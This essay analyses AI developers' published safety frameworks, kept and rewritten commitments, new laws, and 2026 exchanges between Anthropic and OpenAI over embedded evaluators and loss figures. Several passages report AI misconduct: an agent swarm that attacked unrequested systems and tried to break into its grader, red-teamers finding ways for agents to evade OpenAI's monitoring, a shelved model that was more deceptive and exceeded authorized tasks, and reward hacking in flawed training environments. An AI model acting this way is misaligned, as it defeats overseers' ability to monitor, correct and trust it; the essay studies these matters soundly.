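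Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no full framework. One was Mistral, whose home country had hosted the summit. Companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline, and smaller developers may have felt that few people were watching.

*Expected regulation.* Companies might publish frameworks to prepare for laws, or to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary or should follow what companies already do. If so, the companies most exposed to a coming law should act first, and their documents should follow its wording. The early frameworks offer only slight evidence of this. Anthropic said in 2023 that its commitments were in the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much clearer evidence, because the company wrote it to meet legal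 requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside it for practices that go beyond the law, so legal duties do not explain everything the company publishes.

Anthropic and OpenAI published both safety frameworks and model specifications and encouraged other companies to copy them, but the Seoul commitments asked only for frameworks. Frameworks spread to twelve companies, while detailed specifications remained rare. This suggests that a rival's example has much more effect when governments ask for the same thing and set a date. But companies may also avoid specifications because publishing them is riskier, since any user can catch a model breaking one.

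The summit deadline therefore best explains the frameworks of February 2025. The earlier ones are harder to explain, because Anthropic's example, ARC Evals' advice and the British government's request all reached OpenAI and Google DeepMind within a few months. By May 2024, when governments asked sixteen companies for frameworks, three already had one, and OpenAI said the Seoul commitments matched steps it had already taken. Anthropic's policy may have mattered most by showing governments that a company would accept such a document. If so, unilateral disclosure can spread through governments even when it does not directly persuade rivals. But Anthropic had itself drawn on governments' proposals.

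None of this shows that any company trusted its rivals more or became more willing to slow down. Anthropic clearly hoped others would copy its approach to managing risk, which it said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) should be "exportable". But a company could adopt that approach because a government had asked for it and still expect its competitors to race.

### The document and the conduct

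Publishing a framework is much easier than following one. To show that a company copied a rival's conduct, we would need to see the company act differently, for example by running new tests, spending more on security or holding back a model it would otherwise have released.

The first two companies were already doing some of what their frameworks describe before they published them. ARC Evals' researchers tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at both. Anthropic worked with the same researchers to test a model similar to Claude 2, and assessed whether it could help with biological weapons. The companies' frameworks later turned practices like these into policy and added commitments about future models, so the tests cannot have been a response to either framework.

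Other companies published promises before they were ready to carry them out. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that Google DeepMind had already tried some of its tests but did not expect to implement the whole framework until early 2025. Magic, a small developer of coding models, promised to prepare a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a public coding benchmark. That may be reasonable for a company whose models are still weak, but it meant Magic could publish a framework without yet changing much about how the company operated.

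Even after a company puts its framework into practice, outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is keeping its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes the commitments as so vague that readers often cannot judge this or predict a company's decisions. OpenAI's first framework left final decisions to its leadership, although the board could overrule those decisions. Microsoft's framework lets executives approve a model if the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

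Publishing test results is one of the few things developers do that outsiders can see. Six of the thirteen developers in the 2025 Transparency Index had safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Only four of the thirteen published risk-test results at release, so at least two companies had copied the framework but not the practice of publishing these results.

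## Whether published commitments were kept, and when law replaced them

If a company publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, its competitors learn nothing they can rely on. The White House commitments of 2023 are the broadest test of whether AI companies keep their promises, because sixteen companies made much the same promises and researchers have scored all sixteen.

### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

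Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: security for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

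The average score was 53%, though the figure ranges from 52% to 54% across versions of the study. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Scores varied even more between indicators than between companies.

| What companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| **Report what their models can do** | 16 |
| **Report which uses are inappropriate** | 15 |
| **Share information with other companies** | 9 |
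| **Share information with governments** | 2 |
| **Test for every risk the commitments list** | 2 |
| **Run a program to detect insider threats** | 1 |
| **Help citizens understand AI** | 0 |

The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest average score of the eight, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on it, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met only two of the three indicators.

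A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep quiet about its security to avoid helping thieves. If ten of the sixteen companies protected their model weights well but only five of them described how, eleven companies would score zero, including five that had kept their promise. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so they had little to protect.

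Scores can be too generous as well. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, but several of them make no models that produce either. Transformer found in 2024 that Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded important ones, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards. The White House text was so vague that these programs arguably complied. Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o through internal testing in a week. OpenAI earned all three points for testing, and the report could not have lowered that score because Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports.

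The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of their high score reflects what they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it.

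### Safety reports that came late

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a system card, and in 2025 several large developers were late.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was coming. According to TIME, the card came 22 days after the model, and only a brief section of its eight pages covered safety tests. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a campaign group, records that Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them.

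OpenAI published the system card for its research agent, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the agent. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI nevertheless listed Deep Research among the releases for which it had published its findings, and promised to keep publishing them with each frontier model. That same month, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. According to Fortune, OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier models, it could skip the report without admitting that it had broken its promise.

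xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI. The version of xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on the company's website is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

It is debatable whether these delays broke any promise, because the Seoul commitments did not say how soon after a release a company had to report. A promise without a deadline is hard to break, so it constrains a company only weakly. Google maintained that it was keeping the commitments, while PauseAI accused it of violating their "spirit".

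Google's punishment was bad publicity. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers had signed an open letter from PauseAI about the delay. Criticism may have helped, since Google expanded its card after an expert called it meager. But Google evidently preferred being criticized to finishing the report sooner or launching the model about three weeks later.

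xAI may have lost some business customers. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 through its cloud service, warns buyers that its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offers there, with a higher risk of harmful content. However, that warning concerns the model's behavior, and a punctual card would not have prevented it.

### Promises that depend on a rival

OpenAI's 2025 framework also says what the company may do if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Under this clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for the type of risk concerned, once it has rigorously confirmed the facts, on three conditions:

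- it judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

Suppose we could rate safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI required a rating of 90 when a rival released a similar model with safeguards rated 40. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 41. The first condition might stop the drop sooner, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. The developer with the weakest safeguards could therefore lead a much more careful one to lower its standards.

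The clause may also make OpenAI's promise easier for rivals to believe, because OpenAI would have less reason to abandon a conditional promise when competition got harder. It requires a public announcement, so outsiders should know if OpenAI uses it.

Under a less conspicuous passage, which may matter more, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose when it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary release decision without any announcement.

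Fortune (2025) reported some criticism of the clause, along with complaints that OpenAI had dropped mandatory tests for persuasion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside reader, argued more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause six months earlier, in a footnote. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organization GovAI, that many people still thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company did not correct them. An escape clause seems to hurt a company less when few people notice it.

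### Anthropic's promise to halt alone

Anthropic's promise to pause weakened in two stages.

| Version of the policy | What Anthropic said about halting |
|---|---|
| **September 2023** | It would pause if its safeguards fell behind, except perhaps in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer |
| **October 2024** | It would pause, but might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
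| **February 2026** | It would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and its own were weaker |

In 2023 Anthropic set itself a high standard but reserved the right to lower it. In February 2026 it replaced that with a lower standard, which it will raise if it has a clear lead or if its competitors raise theirs. Anthropic still recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

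Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, since the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen. Its announcement also gave two further reasons. First, its test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, one company might not be able to build some of the safeguards Anthropic would eventually need. RAND had described its highest security standard as "currently not possible".

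Williams and Freund say that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

Of the two games, Anthropic's description of itself now fits the assurance game, because it says it is willing to hold back if the others do. But it asks for strong evidence about all of its relevant competitors. If there were five and it was 90% sure of each, it would be only 59% sure of all five. Competitors could raise that figure by letting outsiders verify their safeguards, and Anthropic's policy says that such demonstrations may help to avoid a race to the bottom. This is one of the few places where a developer has written down how a rival's openness could change what it does.

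The revision did not weaken Anthropic's existing safeguards, and it introduced the company's risk reports and public safety goals. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models, although its policy no longer promised that it would halt alone. So a company that withdraws a promise may still show restraint, but its rivals can't count on that restraint.

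Anthropic had made smaller changes before. In 2024 it admitted completing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third-level security standard to a model, it narrowed the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such attacks added little to the risks the standard was meant to address. The change may have been sensible, but it made the standard easier to meet.

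The main harm from the 2026 revision was a loss of trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many people who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything. If they are right, the revision also hurts other developers, because rivals and regulators will be slower to believe them too. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more transparent in return.

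A company that finds a promise too burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Suppose the harm to the company would be 10 points if it kept the promise and lost business, 12 if it broke the promise and lost trust, and 4 if it openly rewrote the promise. Rewriting is then its best option, even though it would rather keep the promise than break it. The company therefore has reason to keep the promise only while the harm from doing so is less than 4 points.

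### What the law now requires

Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have made some of these voluntary practices compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice explains how companies can comply.

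| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Strictest duties above about 10²⁵ operations |
| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report by the time each new model comes out | Much the same | Assess and reduce serious risks; report to the European Commission |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | Varies with the harm |
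| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Companies don't have to sign the EU code, but those that refuse, as Meta did, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines.

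These laws have changed what companies publish. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before the California law took effect, and stated that the new version complied with it. EU rules also brought back a subject that OpenAI had dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The EU code, however, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, and it is one of four risk categories in the framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not yet defined levels for it, although it has done so for the other three.

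California's law also addresses late system cards by now requiring developers to publish their reports by the time they release the model. But the requirement may not cover every important model. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the law's threshold, if the company's published figure for them includes everything the law counts, including later rounds of training.

California can also fine a large developer for not following its own framework, which raises the cost of breaking a promise. But the developer can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In the example above, a fine might raise the cost of breaking the promise from 12 to 15, but rewriting the promise would still cost 4.

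OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a compliance document separate from their voluntary framework. Separate documents may just be easier to organize, because the laws define risks differently than the companies do. The separation may also keep the companies' more ambitious promises out of the document that a court would enforce.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the fine. If a company would gain $100 million by ignoring a duty and has a 50% chance of being caught, only a fine above $200 million would deter it. California would have to prove more than 200 violations to impose that much, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million for a single breach.

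### Law as a separate route to agreement

Legislation could produce the openness or restraint that the reciprocity view predicts, even if the companies don't trust each other. One company tries a practice voluntarily, lawmakers see that it works and require it of everyone, and rivals comply to avoid penalties.

Suppose two companies can each publish the full results of their risk tests. A company that publishes loses 2 points, because it helps its rival and invites lawsuits, but it also raises public trust in AI, which is worth 1.5 points to each company. If both publish, each gains 1 point. But each company is half a point better off not publishing, whatever the other does. An expected fine of more than half a point for not publishing makes publishing the better choice for both.

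Lawmakers do not know in advance how much publishing would burden companies, but a company that already publishes can help them find out. Anthropic says that it met its third-level safeguards at a reasonable cost, but that higher levels might require help from governments. Such evidence can help lawmakers decide what to require now and what needs government support first.

Anthropic says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and that the ideas behind these policies helped inform the laws in California, New York and the EU. Williams and Freund also describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws. California requires developers to publish the same kind of document that twelve companies had already published voluntarily. But the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the first framework, so companies shaped the details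 of European regulation more than the decision to regulate.

So far the move from voluntary commitments to law has mainly made disclosure compulsory. The California law lets a company choose its own safety standards, and no American law requires a company to stop training when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that discussions of safety had yet to make meaningful progress at the federal level, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. METR (2025) based a sample framework mainly on the EU code and partly on California's law, and warns that it does not believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels. Companies that do only what the law requires may therefore take risks that METR considers too high.

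### Do leading companies write rules to suit themselves?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large AI company might welcome paperwork that a small competitor could not afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, of trying to capture regulators by spreading fear.

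It is reasonable to worry that compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs any company $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $50 million in revenue, but only 0.025% for one with $20 billion.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, replied that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models still have some duties, but not the most demanding ones, which include publishing a framework. For a company just above the limit, the same $5 million would be 1% of revenue.

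Revenue limits do not protect large competitors from a rule that suits one of them. Lawmakers can check for such a rule by asking what its supporters would have to change. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would have violated the duty to publish a report by the time of release, and the European rules made OpenAI return to a risk it had dropped. These rules therefore required more than the leading companies were already doing. A proposal that required nothing new of its main corporate supporter would deserve more suspicion.

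A law changes incentives only for the companies it covers. A Chinese developer that does no business in California or the EU can ignore the rules in both places, and American companies can cite this as a reason to resist stricter rules.

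## Outside evaluators and training-loss figures: two exchanges between Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic publicly promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI responded with the same promise. In November, OpenAI published its pretraining loss, and Anthropic then published its own. No law or summit deadline required these steps, so the two exchanges are a better test of the reciprocity view than the spread of safety frameworks was.

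### The promises of September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why AI companies should slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an accident at OpenAI, where a swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei thought more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere.

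Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. It promised outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei called this the key to verifying any promise about pace.

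On 12 September, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. The promise was close to cheap talk, because OpenAI could decide later what it meant. Ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, not just before launch, but it named no partner and set no terms for access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

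On 29 September several leading American companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. An occasional audit might satisfy that pledge, whereas Amodei had promised continuous access. OpenAI could then fulfill its Accord pledge without doing what Altman had promised.

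### What each company gave its evaluators

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic also named the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

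OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Much like an employee's | Some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the assessment |
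| **Duration** | Ongoing, according to Amodei's promise | Four months for Apollo's pilot |
| **Scope** | Safety practices, models and training | Specific questions for each assessor |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its results | Apollo will publish two reports; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say that it did | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |

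OpenAI's assessors still have extensive access, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints* (copies of a model saved partway through training), depending on the task. Apollo's team of six will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behavior. METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage after pretraining in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. METR chooses what to look for within that run.

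However, a problem may lie outside the questions OpenAI and its assessors have agreed on. Someone with an employee's access who hears about a strange result in another project can look into it. Apollo can talk to OpenAI's staff, but it can publish what they say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

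The evaluators also differ in independence. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers debug training. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and the partners are credible, but he concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention that promise. This roughly fits the reputation view, which predicts that a company will match its rival's announcement at once and later deliver a less demanding version. However, OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may widen access later.

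OpenAI has also let METR publish findings that a careless company would have wanted to hide. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) described three weeks of tests by two researchers with deep access, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The evaluators therefore changed OpenAI's practice, although this is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds to Anthropic.

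### The evidence METR could not publish

Anthropic gave its evaluators more access, though the public saw only part of what they found. On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

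This is a good reason for secrecy, since a rival that learned which uses of AI sped up research most could copy them. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, so outsiders need some way to tell whether it is the real one. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. METR and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, and outside experts who haven't seen it can't help them.

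Readers therefore depend on METR being willing to criticize Anthropic, and there is some evidence that it is. In May, METR (2026) published a review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of evidence that had appeared since.

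Anthropic had already published some measurements of how AI was changing its work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives these figures, among others:

- By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Before February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits.
- In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024.
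- In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI.
- Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times faster.

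Anthropic cautions that the amount of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that staff probably overestimated their gains somewhat. METR's criticism of the earlier survey is another reason not to rely heavily on the poll. A rival would learn from these figures that AI can greatly speed up AI research, which is a reason to hurry, but would learn little about how to achieve this.

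### What OpenAI's loss figures revealed

A model reads a test text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures: losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

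The difference is large relative to the earlier rate of progress. Cotra and Denain calculated that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is the sevenfold acceleration mentioned at the start. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new one.

The competitive harm that Pachocki acknowledged could be large, because rivals can use the figures to estimate OpenAI's future progress as well as its current position. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68–0.70. If the loss kept falling at the recent rate, it would go from 0.76 to that range in roughly five or six months. A company that had expected several more years of slow progress would have good reason to speed up.

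The loss may have fallen because AI has started to speed up research, in which case the acceleration may continue. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers the less alarming explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then caught up by applying two years of research at once and using computing power that had built up in the meantime. A catch-up like this can't continue indefinitely, so a rival that accepted gw's explanation would have less reason to hurry.

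The measurements may also be misleading. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it split text into tokens, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the same break in their trends. To explain the discrepancy, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

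### Why outsiders cannot compare the two curves directly

Anthropic's curve does not show whether Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, because each company tested its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, points out that two equally capable models can also have very different losses if they split text differently.

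Suppose Anthropic's model split a file into 1,000 tokens and OpenAI's split the same file into 800. If both models predicted the file equally well, with a total loss of 800 each, Anthropic's average loss per token would be 0.80 and OpenAI's would be 1.00. If both models then improved equally and each total fell to 760, Anthropic's average would fall by 0.04, to 0.76, and OpenAI's by 0.05, to 0.95.

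In that example, both losses fall by 5%, yet even the slopes differ. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) more cautiously limits the comparison to their shapes. A rival can reasonably use the curves to ask whether Anthropic's progress sped up when OpenAI's did, but not to ask which company has the better model.

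The companies could fix part of this by measuring every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. They would need a text that neither had used for training and someone both trusted to run the test.

### How a limit on loss could go wrong

Pachocki had proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan praised OpenAI for sharing the data and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to using loss as the limit.

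Loss does not capture what a model learns after pretraining. oaoage gives these examples, using Anthropic's own index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. A rule that stopped any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

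A company could also make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Kaplan thinks it would give up almost nothing by doing this, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). Suppose 1% of the test's tokens belong to some unusual formatting, and the company removes that formatting from its training data. If the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 6, the average rises by 0.05. That would hide about four months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate, and few customers would notice. A deliberately silly example of the same principle is a model that never writes the letter Z.

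Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of *environments*, which are practice tasks that are scored. If the scoring is faulty, a model can learn to cheat. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train models, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

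These are objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki had not proposed. Kaplan wants companies to track three other things as well:

- how capable a model is after all its training;
- how well it can evade monitoring;
- how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The last two are closer to the actual danger, but harder to measure. In its redacted report on Anthropic, METR tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research, and even people who saw all the evidence found much of it ambiguous.

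The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a broader proposal that OpenAI had made in the meantime. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise the limits over time, and each would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. Both companies want progress to depend on safeguards but haven't agreed how to measure progress. A limit on loss might stop one company well before the other, and nobody can tell which from curves that use different scales. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others, which could help settle this.

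### Delays that nobody asked for

Both companies also delayed models that autumn. On 28 September, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

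This delay shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up an advantage for safety. Customers don't want a deceptive model that ignores its instructions, so a less careful company might have shelved it too.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. These steps were in addition to its pause in the general release of new models.

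Delaying training is a more informative signal than shelving a bad product, because Anthropic does not yet know how good the model would be. But it may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, so it can keep finding better methods to use in January.

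Neither delay looks like a response to the other. OpenAI shelved its model because of test results, two months before Anthropic announced its delay. Anthropic's announcement came eight days after OpenAI published its loss figures, but Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as a way to show that it believes in the principles it wants legislators to adopt.

### How far each exchange got

The reciprocity argument holds only if a rival notices and understands a disclosure, trusts the company more for it, and would rather reciprocate than take advantage. The exchanges must then lead to terms that each side can check.

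| | Evaluators | Loss figures |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival notices and understands** | Yes | Noticed, but its meaning is disputed |
| **Rival trusts the company more** | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| **Rival answers instead of taking advantage** | Partly, with narrower access | Yes, with openness but not restraint |
| **Terms that each side can check** | Partly, through evaluators | Not yet |

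The best evidence for reciprocity is that Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about what to keep secret. On 15 October it cited computing power and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that it could not share publicly. Three weeks later, METR published the heavily redacted assessment. On 4 December, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its figures, Anthropic published its loss curve and some information about its computing power. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that METR's unredacted report already contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he had no inside information. If he was right, Anthropic released figures in December that it had withheld in November.

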